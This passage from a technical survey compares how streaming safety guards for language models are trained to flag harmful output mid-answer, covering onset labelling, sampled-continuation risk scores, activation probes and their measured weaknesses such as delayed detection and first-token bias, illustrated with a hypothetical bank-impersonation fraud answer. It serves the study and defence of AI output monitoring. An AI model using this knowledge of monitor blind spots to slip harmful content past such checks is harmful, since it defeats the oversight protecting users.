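The procedure also assigns only two labels, safe and unsafe. The third label, uncertain, presumably comes from a separate annotation step, which records what the answer is doing (refusing or warning, for example), how strong the evidence of risk is and which policy category the text violates. A prefix that ends at sentence 5 of the bank answer, where the draft is announced, should probably be labeled uncertain under the written definitions, but the sampling rule would label it safe.

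Yu and colleagues describe three quality checks. First, they remove examples with missing fields, invalid categories or inconsistent labels. Second, they look for unsafe prefixes that later turn safe. Third, they inspect a subset by hand to see whether the annotated first unsafe sentence matches the evidence in the prefix. Only the third check directly tests whether the onset is marked in the right place. Yu and colleagues did this inspection themselves, without outside annotators, and report neither the size of the subset nor the number of errors they found.

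StreamSafe also covers reasoning text, which some models write before their answer. The program removes the markers between reasoning and answer and treats the two as one text, so the first unsafe sentence may be in the reasoning. Finding it there is useful as an early warning, but if a product hides the reasoning, the onset comes before the reader has seen any harmful text.

The label given to a sentence of reasoning text can also depend on what comes after it. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences of reasoning by their function, such as suppressing a refusal or breaking a harmful task into steps. A statement that something is illegal counts as a safe acknowledgement of risk if a refusal follows, but as a harmful, "performative" disclaimer if the model complies. The labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could tell these apart because it received the complete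 text with every sentence, whereas a guard that has read only as far as the disclaimer can't. If the caveat in sentence 2 of the bank answer is a warning about fraud, this scheme would make it the first harmful sentence.

*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka, 2025) largely avoids the problem. Its labels for 52,473 reasoning sentences include "state legal concern", which applies to a sentence regardless of what follows it.

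Sentence labels from a model are cheap, at least. Kakkar and colleagues paid $22.38 for theirs.

### Characters

*HaloGuard 2.0* stores the onset as a character position and finds it differently in each of its two English training corpora. For the first corpus, a language model acting as judge quotes the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe, and a program looks up the quotation in the answer, so the judge doesn't have to count characters, which language models do badly. If the quotation isn't exact, the program can ignore minor differences or match only its opening. If two judges disagree about an answer, it gets no onset and isn't used in training. This keeps out doubtful labels, but it probably also removes many of the borderline answers a guard could learn most from.

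For the second corpus, a model writes a safe opening and a harmful continuation as separate pieces. The point where they join is known from the start and is treated as the onset of harm, but the harm may begin later. If the harmful piece of the bank answer began with the announcement of the draft, the onset would be marked at sentence 5, although the text might not break the policy until sentence 7. A separate judge confirms that each finished answer deserves its safe or unsafe label, but doesn't check where the harm begins.

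The training then converts the character position into a label for every token. Let $o$ be the first token that ends after the onset character. The label at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is safe, or } t < o, \\ 1 & \text{if the answer is unsafe and } t \ge o. \end{cases}$$

The rule has no grace period, so the guard should already say "unsafe" at token $o$. The tokens around the onset also count for more. If $p_t$ is the guard's probability of "unsafe" and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the guard gives less probability to the correct label, then the training minimises

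$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{CE}(\ell_t, p_t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Here the weight $w_t$ is $\lambda$ for the onset token and the 16 tokens on either side of it, and 1 for every other token. The developers set $\lambda$ to 5 for the first corpus and 3 for the second. Safe answers and answers that are harmful from the first token have a weight of 1 throughout, because they contain no transition from safe to harmful.

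At 20 tokens per sentence, the bank answer has 200 tokens. If its onset is the start of sentence 7, then $o = 121$. Tokens 1 to 120 are labeled 0, and tokens 121 to 200, including the sign-off, are labeled 1. The extra weight applies to the 33 tokens from 105 to 137, which cover most of the greeting and most of the false claim. These tokens are 16.5% of the answer but carry 50% of the total weight when $\lambda = 5$ and 37% when $\lambda = 3$. The guard therefore learns mainly from the change from the greeting to the false claim.

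The same weighting magnifies mistakes. If the policy prohibited only the request for a password, the correct onset would be the start of sentence 8, and all 20 tokens of sentence 7 would be mislabeled. They are 10% of the answer but would carry 27% of the weight at $\lambda = 5$.

### Where the harm falls in the training data

Li and colleagues report that the harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly over the length of the answers. But in the first corpus of *HaloGuard 2.0*, 97.8% of unsafe answers (141,599 of 144,721) are harmful from the first token.

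These figures measure different things, and both could be true of the same dataset. An answer that is harmful from beginning to end has evenly spread harmful words, and its onset is at the first token. An even spread is evidence against late onsets followed by continuous harm, because that pattern would make harmful words more common towards the end.

Harmful sentences are spread evenly through FineHarm's harmful answers. If their average rate of 46% also holds at the beginning, roughly half of these answers open with a sentence that the labelling model considered harmless, far more than in the first corpus of *HaloGuard 2.0*. Differences in labelling may explain some of this gap. If a judge starts its quotation of the harmful passage at the word "Sure", the whole answer counts as harmful, whereas a model that labels each sentence separately can label an opening harmless if it only restates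 the request.

The source of the answers probably explains more. The first corpus of *HaloGuard 2.0* comes from models with different amounts of safety training. The well-trained models supplied refusals and hedged answers, and the models with reduced safety training supplied the harmful answers. Models with reduced safety training tend to start answering immediately, without a caveat or refusal.

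Before filtering, an uncensored model also wrote about 41% of FineHarm's harmful answers, and the rest came from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset. A lack of safety training therefore can't fully explain when the harm appears. The requests also matter. One FineHarm request combines a question about a crime with three harmless tasks. The answer completes two of the harmless tasks and condemns the crime before helping with it, so the harm arrives late.

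Reasoning texts show more clearly how much the share of harmful sentences depends on the model. Chacón Menke and colleagues gave four models harmful requests from the same two benchmarks. Sentences that detailed a harmful method made up 4% and 6% of the reasoning from two models, and 20% and 21% from the other two. In the data from Kakkar and colleagues, 68.9% of sentences are harmful, but they kept only texts that an earlier project had labelled harmful or partially harmful, and their harmful categories include disclaimers and excuses.

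The position of the harm affects what a guard learns. If nearly every unsafe answer is harmful from the first token, a guard can do well in training by judging the request and ignoring the answer. Tests on matched pairs showed that the first version of *HaloGuard 2.0* largely did this. Only 3,122 unsafe answers in the first corpus open with safe text. The corpus contains 33,431 answers that partly refuse and partly comply, but more than nine in ten of them cannot fit this pattern. The developers built a second corpus to correct the problem, and 51.2% of its unsafe answers open with safe text.

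These proportions don't measure how often a deployed chatbot's harmful answers begin safely. Deployed models usually have safety training and may well hedge before giving harmful help, so the harmful content could start late more often in real use than in a corpus written by models without such training.

Many existing datasets don't label onsets. The multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* is trained on 251,791 unsafe answers in 17 languages, each with a single verdict, and its training treats each answer as harmful from the first token. For those answers, the guard reverts to the final-answer definition. *ADTGuard* (2026), which presents another streaming guard, notes that finer labels still often require additional assumptions, annotations or sampled continuations.

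## Labelling a prefix by sampling how it could continue

Sampling other endings to a harmful answer can help locate where the harm began. If several models complete the first half of an answer and almost every result is harmful, the first half was probably already leading to harm. This takes a lot of computing, but nobody has to mark the harmful passage by hand. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses this method to find the onset of harm. Kavumba and colleagues train their guard, StreamGuard, on the risk itself instead of an onset.

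### Finding an onset

The Qwen Team needed a label for every token to train Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of its guard, but it had only response-level labels. It converted them by putting each unsafe answer through these steps (and each "controversial" one, whose harmfulness depends on context):

1. Cut the answer after every token, so that a 200-token answer gives 200 prefixes.
2. Have a varied set of language models write several continuations of each prefix.
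3. Have the ordinary Qwen3Guard, which reads finished texts, judge every completed answer.
4. Keep the prefixes for which at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial.
5. Show each of these prefixes to a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with instructions to judge only the text so far and not to predict the rest.
6. Take the first prefix that the larger model also finds unsafe. Its last token is the onset.

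Let $J$ be the ordinary guard's verdict on a completed answer, $c_1, \dots, c_k$ the continuations and $U$ the larger model's verdict on the text so far. The onset is then

$$o = \min\Big\{\, t : \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} J(x, y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, c_j) \ge 0.85 \ \text{ and } \ U(x, y_{\le t}) = 1 \Big\}.$$

Without the check on the text so far, the method would often place the onset at the first word. Suppose the models that write the endings comply with a fraud request 90% of the time. They will probably comply about as often when the answer already begins with "The", so "The" passes the 85% test although it contributes nothing. For requests like this one, the continuation test alone would mark every token unsafe, just as copying the final label does.

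A prefix has to pass both tests, so their order affects only the amount of computation, and the reverse order seems to need less. In the bank answer, the larger model could rule out the 120 prefixes in sentences 1 to 6 with one reading each. Sampling 16 endings for each of them would take 1,920 continuations and the same number of verdicts.

There is little evidence that the resulting onsets are in the right place. The Qwen Team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments, but it didn't publish a figure for the match, name the models that wrote the endings, or say how many endings each prefix received. It tested the trained guard on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence, and the guard's first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. But Kavumba and colleagues report that the marked sentence comes first in 91%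 of these answers, so a guard that flagged the first word of every answer would have scored higher.

### Training on the risk itself

StreamGuard's training target for a prefix is the future risk $h_{\text{future}}(t)$, with a judge's score $\mathcal{O}$ between 0 and 1 in place of the verdict $H$. Nobody can average over every possible ending, so Kavumba and colleagues use a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the full average with the average over a random sample:

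$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}(x, y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, c_m).$$

They set $M$ to 16, with four continuations from each of four models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that counts controversial answers as unsafe. At the last token, nothing remains to sample, so the target is the answer's own label, 0 or 1.

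The guard produces a score $V_\theta$ at every token, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\big[\hat v_t \log V_\theta + (1 - \hat v_t)\log(1 - V_\theta)\big],$$

which is lowest when $V_\theta = \hat v_t$. A target of 0.45 therefore teaches the guard to answer 0.45, not to pick a side.

The bank answer would need about 3,200 continuations if every token had a target. *NExT-Guard* calls the reliance on token-level training a major obstacle to using streaming guards. Kavumba and colleagues reduce the number of continuations by sampling them only for harmful requests, since all the unsafe answers in their data come from such requests. In long answers, they also label the opening densely and the rest at intervals.

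They present portability as another advantage. A guard that splits text into different tokens can't use an onset stored as a token number, but any guard can use a risk score attached to a piece of text. They reused scores built for Llama to train guards based on Google's Gemma and on Qwen. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma guard did slightly better on output moderation than a Llama guard of the same size. An onset stored as a character position, as in *HaloGuard 2.0*, is also portable.

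At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard averaged an F1 score of 81.9 for detecting harmful answers across six test sets, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The two guards also differ in their starting models and training data, so this comparison doesn't settle whether risk scores make better labels than onsets.

### Three prefixes of the bank answer

Suppose the policy prohibits impersonating a bank and each prefix gets 20 continuations, so the 85% test requires 17 unsafe ones. These counts are invented.

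| Answer cut | Unsafe endings | 85% test | Text so far | Qwen3Guard-Stream label | StreamGuard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfway through sentence 5 | 9 of 20 | fails | safe | safe | 0.45 |
| after sentence 5 (announces a draft) | 18 of 20 | passes | safe | safe | 0.90 |
| after sentence 7 (makes the false claim) | 19 of 20 | passes | unsafe | unsafe | 0.95 |

Qwen3Guard-Stream gives the first two prefixes the same label, although one could continue harmlessly or end in fraud and the other almost always ends in fraud. A guard trained on these labels is penalized for flagging the response at the end of sentence 5. StreamGuard's targets preserve that difference, but they give nearly the same score, 0.90 and 0.95, to two prefixes of which only the later contains anything a fraudster could use.

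The guards would also stop at different places. StreamGuard flags a prefix that scores above 0.5, and in both papers an answer counts as flagged only after two flagged tokens in a row. If each guard had learned its labels perfectly, StreamGuard would stop the answer in the second half of sentence 5, and Qwen3Guard-Stream would stop it during sentence 7.

### Sampling error

With $M$ independent continuations and a true risk of $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

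$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}},$$

which for $p = 0.85$ and $M = 16$ is $\sqrt{0.1275/16} \approx 0.09$. An estimate of 0.85 could easily come from a prefix whose true risk is 0.75 or 0.95.

This noise can cause wrong labels when a threshold is applied. With 16 continuations, a prefix needs 14 unsafe ones to reach the 85% threshold. A prefix with a true risk of 0.75 does so about 20% of the time. The procedure also takes the first prefix that passes, so it tends to place the onset too early. If ten prefixes in a row have a true risk of 0.75, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. The check on the text so far prevents most of these errors, because it stops sampling noise from placing an onset where the text is harmless. Once the text is clearly harmful, the true risk is usually near 1 and the noise matters little. At a true risk of 0.97, a prefix passes 99% of the time.

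Noise harms StreamGuard less because its targets are too high about as often as they are too low. Over thousands of similar prefixes, the errors largely cancel and the guard learns the average.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured sampling error by estimating the risk of ten-token prefixes from 128 continuations and comparing smaller samples with that estimate. With 16 continuations, the typical error was 0.07, and 3.6% of the prefixes switched between safe and unsafe. With 64, the error fell to 0.03 and the share of prefixes that switched fell to 0.8%. The error of 0.07 is a little below 0.09, which makes sense because many prefixes have risks closer to 0 or 1, where estimates vary less.

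### Who writes the endings and how to combine them

Drawing more continuations reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a bad choice of models. If two of the four models always comply with a request and the other two always refuse, the estimate is 0.5 with no sampling error, but it is wrong for all four.

Kavumba and colleagues retrained StreamGuard, varying which model wrote the endings and how they combined the 16 scores. In the table, the harmless answers resemble answers to dangerous requests, and the harmful ones are the 813 answers from the Qwen Team's test.

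| Variation | F1 | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, mean of 16 scores (the standard setup) | 81.9 | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Median instead of mean | 81.2 | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Highest score | 79.0 | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Lowest score | 80.9 | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| Two models, 32 continuations | 81.1 | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) alone | 80.9 | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) alone | 80.4 | 4.4% | 7.8% |

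If the target is the highest of the 16 scores, one harmful ending is enough to make it high. When the judge's scores are close to 0 or 1, a prefix with a true risk of only 5% gets a high target 56% of the time. If the target is the lowest score, it is high only when all 16 endings are harmful, which happens just 7% of the time at a true risk of 85%. The results fit this pattern, but the differences are smaller than these figures might suggest.

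The choice of model had effects of a similar size. The guard trained on Qwen2.5's continuations missed 7.8% of the harmful answers, compared with 4.6% for the guard trained on Llama's. Qwen2.5 may have written fewer harmful continuations, which would lower the training targets. The mixture of two models scored lower on F1 than the standard setup despite having twice as many continuations, so variety seems to matter more than sample size. However, the gaps are small, and the results for single models varied between training runs. For example, the error rate on harmless answers for Llama alone was 5.2% ± 0.8 percentage points.

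The density of the labels hardly affected the guard's F1. A version with labels on each of the first 16 tokens and then on every eighth token scored 82.0. For the bank answer, that means about 620 continuations instead of 3,200. A version with labels on only the first token and then every eighth scored 81.9, while one with labels on the first token and then every fourth scored 81.1. More labels should not make a guard worse, and these versions seem to have had only one training run each, so the 0.8-point difference is probably chance. Neighbouring prefixes usually have similar risks, which would explain why the guard can do without most of the labels.

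None of these tests shows whether the targets are right for the model a provider runs, which may refuse far more often than Llama and Qwen do.

### Who judges the endings

Huang and colleagues compared four judges on finished answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and counted the dataset's own labels as correct. GPT-5 caught 99.6% of the unsafe answers but called 41% of the safe ones unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly flagged 39% of the safe answers, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged 49%. CalibEval, which Huang and colleagues trained, caught 94% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe ones.

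Such errors shift every risk estimate. If a judge catches a share $a$ of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $b$ of safe ones, a prefix with a true risk of $p$ gets an average score of

$$a\,p + b\,(1 - p).$$

With GPT-5's rates, a prefix whose endings are all safe would score 0.41. The 85% threshold would then correspond to a true risk of about 75%, compared with about 89% with CalibEval's rates. A threshold tuned for one judge therefore corresponds to a different true risk with another.

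Part of the disagreement may be about policy. GPT-5 may apply stricter rules than the dataset's annotators did, in which case many of its "errors" are differences of opinion. CalibEval may have learned those annotators' standards, depending on its training data. A policy difference is still a problem, because the labels then reflect the judge's policy whether or not the provider shares it.

Qwen3Guard judged the sampled endings that determined the labels for both Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard. In the strict mode used for StreamGuard's labels, its 8-billion-parameter version has F1 scores from 70.5 to 92.1 on seven English sets of answers, so its reliability varies considerably with the material. If it tends to label a certain kind of harmless answer as harmful, both guards probably learned the same error, and sampling more continuations would not correct it.

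### Blaming the prefix for the model

Kavumba and colleagues' objection to copied final labels can also apply to risk scores. If the models that write the endings nearly always comply with a harmful request, the prefix "The" gets a target close to 1, and StreamGuard has no check on the text so far that would lower it. The target is a correct forecast for those models, but training on it can lead the guard to judge the request and pay little attention to the answer.

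One remedy would be to measure the risk before the answer begins. If 88% of complete answers to the request are harmful, and 90% of those that begin with "The" are, the word accounts for at most 2 points. A jump from 20% to 90% during sentence 5 would show that the sentence changed the outcome. The total risk would still be the better guide for deciding when to stop the stream, but the change in risk would better identify which words made the answer dangerous.

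The opposite error can also occur. A cautious model given the bank answer up to and including the false claim may break off and warn the reader about fraud. If the judge accepts this as safe, the prefix can fail the 85% test even though the false claim is already on the screen, and the onset moves to a later token.

### Predicting the ending while the answer streams

The guards described so far use continuations only in training. FreoStream, a system by Wang and colleagues, instead predicts the rest of the answer during the conversation. An ordinary streaming guard reads every token. When it raises an alarm, a second version of the same model briefly summarises what will probably come next, reasons about the text together with that summary, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The chatbot keeps writing during the second check, so unless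 the provider holds the text back, a correct alarm takes effect later than it would without that check.

To train the second model, Wang and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream over a collection of answers and cut each flagged answer just before the first flag. GPT-4o summarised the likely continuation from the prefix alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded poor matches. GPT-4o was then given the correct verdict and wrote the reasoning for it. That verdict came from the source of the answer, so the model in effect learns the final-answer label. Discarding poor matches also removes many prefixes that could have led to either a harmful or a harmless answer, which may make the model overconfident.

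With GPT-4o as the chatbot and a guard of 0.6 billion parameters, the second opinion cut the retrained guard's rate of needless refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%. The original guard's rate was 28.4%. Slightly more attacks succeeded with the second opinion (12.5%) than without it (12.0%). Some of the training material came from the same family as one of the four refusal tests, but the rate fell on the other three as well.

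This comparison removes the whole second opinion, so it can't show that predicting the ending is what helps. A model that reasoned about the prefix without predicting the ending might do as well. In the paper's own example, the first guard flags a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud, but the second model lets it continue because the request describes it as educational. This raises a further doubt, because a working guide is just as useful to a fraudster.

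Wang and colleagues also retrained the first guard, which brought successful attacks down from 17.2%. They compute one training step, $g^s$, from token labels supplied by Qwen3Guard-Stream, and another, $g^r$, from the reasoning examples. They keep only the part of $g^r$ that lies along $g^s$ and add it. With their settings, and leaving out a tiny constant, the result is

$$g^s + \frac{\langle g^r, g^s\rangle}{\lVert g^s\rVert^2}\, g^s = (1 + \beta)\, g^s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle g^r, g^s\rangle}{\lVert g^s\rVert^2}.$$

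The reasoning examples can thus lengthen, shorten or reverse a step, but they can't otherwise change its direction. Most of the improvement probably comes from further training on the token labels. Two of the four kinds of attack in the test also appear in the training data, which would help too.

### Reading the words the model nearly chose

Huang and colleagues train their guard, ProbGuard, on the share of 16 continuations that CalibEval judges unsafe, much as StreamGuard is trained, but they give it different input. At each step, ProbGuard receives the 50 most likely candidates for the next token, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the vectors, weighted by probability. The candidates that the model didn't draw can't affect how the response ends, but they carry information about the model. A model that almost began with a refusal is more likely to refuse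 later than one that gave a refusal no probability. The average doesn't record which token the model drew, although the candidates at the next step partly reveal it.

Huang and colleagues sample each continuation from the model that wrote the prefix, so the target is the risk for that model rather than for a mixture. In a test on ten-token prefixes written by Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had a typical error of 0.12, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of 13 other methods. The comparison favours ProbGuard because Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to judge the text so far, and the test counts it as an error to call a harmless prefix safe if most of its continuations are harmful. The test did not include StreamGuard, the closest rival.

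When given the drawn tokens instead of the probabilities, the same guard had a typical error of 0.13, almost as low as with the probabilities. Most of its advantage over the other methods therefore comes from training on the future risk. The probabilities helped somewhat more when a guard trained on Qwen3-8B assessed Llama 3, with an error of 0.15 compared with 0.17 for tokens. The documentation for the released models, also titled *ProbGuard*, warns that results depend on the model under observation, how it draws its tokens and the length of the prefix. The guard also needs access to the model's probabilities.

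Huang and colleagues then had ProbGuard decide after ten tokens whether to stop an answer. On two sets of harmful requests, six kinds of attack had succeeded against the unprotected model an average of 54% and 38% of the time. With ProbGuard, none succeeded more than 1% of the time. But ten tokens of the bank answer cover half of the sentence that restates the request, so ProbGuard's decision depends mostly on the request and the start of the model's response. Llama Guard 3, which was built for finished texts and doesn't forecast, reduced the averages to 3.7% and 1.2% using the same ten tokens. The experiment contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often a guard stops harmless answers, and a guard that stopped every answer would have scored 0%.

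## Learning prefix scores from labels on finished answers

Most safety datasets give one label per finished answer and don't record where the harm began. A guard can still learn from these labels to score every prefix. Similar openings appear in many answers, some harmful and some harmless, so the guard can learn how likely an answer with a given opening is to turn out harmful. This takes much less work than marking harmful passages or sampling continuations. But the label doesn't show which part of the text led to it, so the guard may learn to rely on the wrong part.

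### Training every position toward the final label

Anthropic built the output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier is itself a language model, with an added linear layer that computes a score $z_t$ at each token. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this score into $p_t$, the probability that the full answer is harmful. If $y$ is the final label and $\mathrm{CE}$ the cross-entropy, training minimises

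$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}(y, p_t), \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Anthropic adds it to regularise the training, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The second term works much like StreamGuard's training, but with one continuation instead of 16. The rest of each training answer serves as the sampled ending, and the answer's label serves as the judge's score. One ending gives a noisier estimate than 16, but the noise still averages out across training answers. The score is therefore a forecast for the model that wrote those answers, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

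The sum treats each position separately, although in use a single score above the threshold ends the whole answer. Suppose a harmless answer of 200 tokens scores 0.9 at token 30 and 0.01 everywhere else. The classifier would cut it off at token 30, yet the mistake affects only one of the 200 terms, and the sum comes to 4.3. Anthropic therefore also uses the running maximum:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s).$$

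The 0.9 now counts at every token from 30 to 200, and the sum rises to 394. In a harmful answer, a dip after the first high score does not increase the sum, which suits a classifier that would already have stopped the stream.

The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token so far receives a training signal. In the example, the classifier learns nothing from the scores at tokens 31 to 200, and training can become unstable. Anthropic's solution is to shift gradually from one version to the other:

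$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The classifier first learns from every token and later learns to avoid isolated spikes.

In a test using attacks written by paid participants, about 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. Adding a classifier on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The test covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the running maximum contributed.

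### Concentrating the loss on the harmful part

Under both versions, the harmless opening of a harmful answer still has a target of 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers that share a harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. The plain loss pulls the score for the opening toward 0.5. This is correct as a forecast, since half of these answers turn harmful, but Cunningham and colleagues count it as an error because the opening itself is harmless. In effect, they want to use labels on finished answers to learn scores for the text so far.

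They changed the loss in two ways and used it to train a linear probe instead of a separate classifier. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, the numbers that the chatbot's own model computes while producing its next token.

The first change is to average the score over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Averaging the scores over the last 16 tokens reduces the effect of isolated spikes. A token with a score of 8 alone gives a probability above 99.9%, but if the 15 tokens before it score −4, the average is −3.25 and the probability is 4%. Averaging also delays detection. If the score jumps from −4 to 4 at the start of the false claim in the bank answer, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth token of that sentence. A one-word slur might never raise the average enough, but usable information about weapons takes many sentences.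 Cunningham and colleagues found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

The second change gives each position a weight that grows with its score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=16}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=16}^{T} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

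The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose that partway through training the bank answer has an average score of −4 up to the end of the greeting and 4 from the false claim onwards. With equal weighting, the harmless positions would have 57% of the total weight. With this weighting they have about 0.04%, so giving the opening a low score adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. In a harmless answer of the same length that scores −4 throughout, all positions have equal weight, so the same opening has 57% of the total. The harmless answers therefore train the probe to score the opening as safe, and the harmful answers do little to counteract this.

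The weighting also penalizes false alarms. If the values at ten positions in that harmless answer rose to 2, those positions would carry 96% of the answer's weight. The running maximum has a similar effect, but the weighting still gives every position some training signal.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. They set each version's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations. The most attacks got through with neither change, fewer got through with either change alone, and the fewest got through with both. The combined version also did better than the running maximum and the gradual shift from 2025. When the probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, it let about 1.4% of attacks through, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small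 but complete language model.

The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, so it doesn't measure how early the alarm came. The loss also does little to train the probe to raise alarms early. Once the probe gives the password request in sentence 8 a high score, the false claim in sentence 7 carries little weight in the loss, so the score at sentence 7 can stay low.

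The weights also depend on the probe's own scores, which are unreliable when training starts. The *SingProbe Technical Report* points out that a token with a high score by accident then gets too much weight, and if it is in a harmful answer, training pushes its score even higher. SingProbe therefore multiplies the scores in the weighting formula by a factor that is close to zero while they are all similar and rises to 1 as they spread out, so training begins with equal weights. The formula also uses probabilities instead of raw scores. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so no weight can be more than $e^{1/T}$ times another in the same answer, where $T$ is the temperature.

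### Tying the tokens to the whole answer

Li and colleagues use the final label differently. Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, has one scorer for tokens and a second, "holistic" scorer that judges the finished answer from its last token. They train both together and remove the holistic scorer before deployment. The loss is

$$\alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}},$$

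where the first two terms are the cross-entropies of the two scorers. The third is a consistency loss, which enforces the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the holistic score and $c_{\text{tok}}$ the highest token score, then

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}).$$

If the holistic score is 0.95 and no token scores above 0.2, the loss is 1.43. Raising the highest token score to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.10. Li and colleagues also state the converse, that a harmless answer contains no harmful tokens, but the formula barely penalizes violations. For example, a holistic score of 0.05 with a token at 0.9 gives a loss of 0.005.

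The consistency loss should therefore reduce missed harm and perhaps increase false positives. That happened at two of the three sizes.

| Guard (parameters) | Harmful answers missed, without → with | Harmless answers flagged, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.1% → 4.8% | 1.1% → 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 8.5% → 2.0% | 6.5% → 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 7.6% → 2.8% | 0.7% → 2.3% |

At 1.5 billion parameters both errors fell, which the formula doesn't explain. The guards also learn from the word labels in FineHarm, so these results don't show how well they would perform if trained on the final label alone.

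The 2025 output classifier from Constitutional Classifiers scores every token and can stop the answer at any of them, and *HaloGuard 2.0* lists it as a streaming guard. Li and colleagues mistakenly write that Constitutional Classifiers typically take complete outputs and don't natively support streaming, perhaps because the training labels belong to complete outputs. The mistake affects how to read their main comparison, because they compared their guard only with classifiers trained on complete answers, and not with one trained to predict the final label from every prefix. Such training needs no token labels, and it might have produced some of the improvement they attribute to those labels.

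### Reading the activations of the model that writes

Any guard that runs as a separate model has to process text that the chatbot's model has already processed. A probe avoids this by reading the activations that the chatbot's model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a guard. The activations also contain information about the whole conversation so far, because the model uses it to choose the next token.

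A probe that uses little compute can work alongside a larger classifier. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score is then combined with the probe's. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agree less than those of two separate classifiers do.

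*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small network to the last layer of the chatbot's model to classify each token as safe or unsafe. It first gives every token the label of the whole text, then corrects the token labels during training. For each class, it keeps a prototype, a running average of the activations of the tokens that the network assigns to that class most confidently. It then moves each token's label toward the class whose prototype its activations resemble more. A word like "the", which has similar activations in safe and unsafe texts, can thus lose most of its "unsafe" label. The labels stay fixed for the first 2,000 training steps because the early prototypes are unreliable.

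Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, provides rare direct evidence about copied labels. The network's average F1 score on answers was 81.7 with the corrections and 80.0 with no token labels. With copied labels and no corrections, it was slightly worse, at 79.7. It is less clear whether the corrected scores are right for individual tokens. Xuan and colleagues had annotators label 2,694 tokens from 30 exchanges, and the network reached an F1 of 84.7 on them. Since 65% of those tokens were unsafe, calling every token unsafe would have scored 78.6.

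In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) use a probe on a single middle layer to reproduce most of a strong guard model's decisions in less than a millisecond per token. They describe the probe as a surrogate that favours speed over accuracy. It presumably copies the guard's mistakes too. Reading only one layer may also reduce accuracy, since Cunningham and colleagues missed more attacks whenever they used fewer layers. *PlugGuard*, a later version of *Kelp*, is larger, at 20 million parameters, but still adds less than half a millisecond per token. Its reported F1 score is 22.8% above those of earlier streaming guards, on tests that include its own benchmark.

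These methods need access to the model's internals, and each probe works only with the model it was trained on. The Sing Team trained separate versions of SingProbe for 29 models. But SingProbe's measured overhead is below 0.5%.

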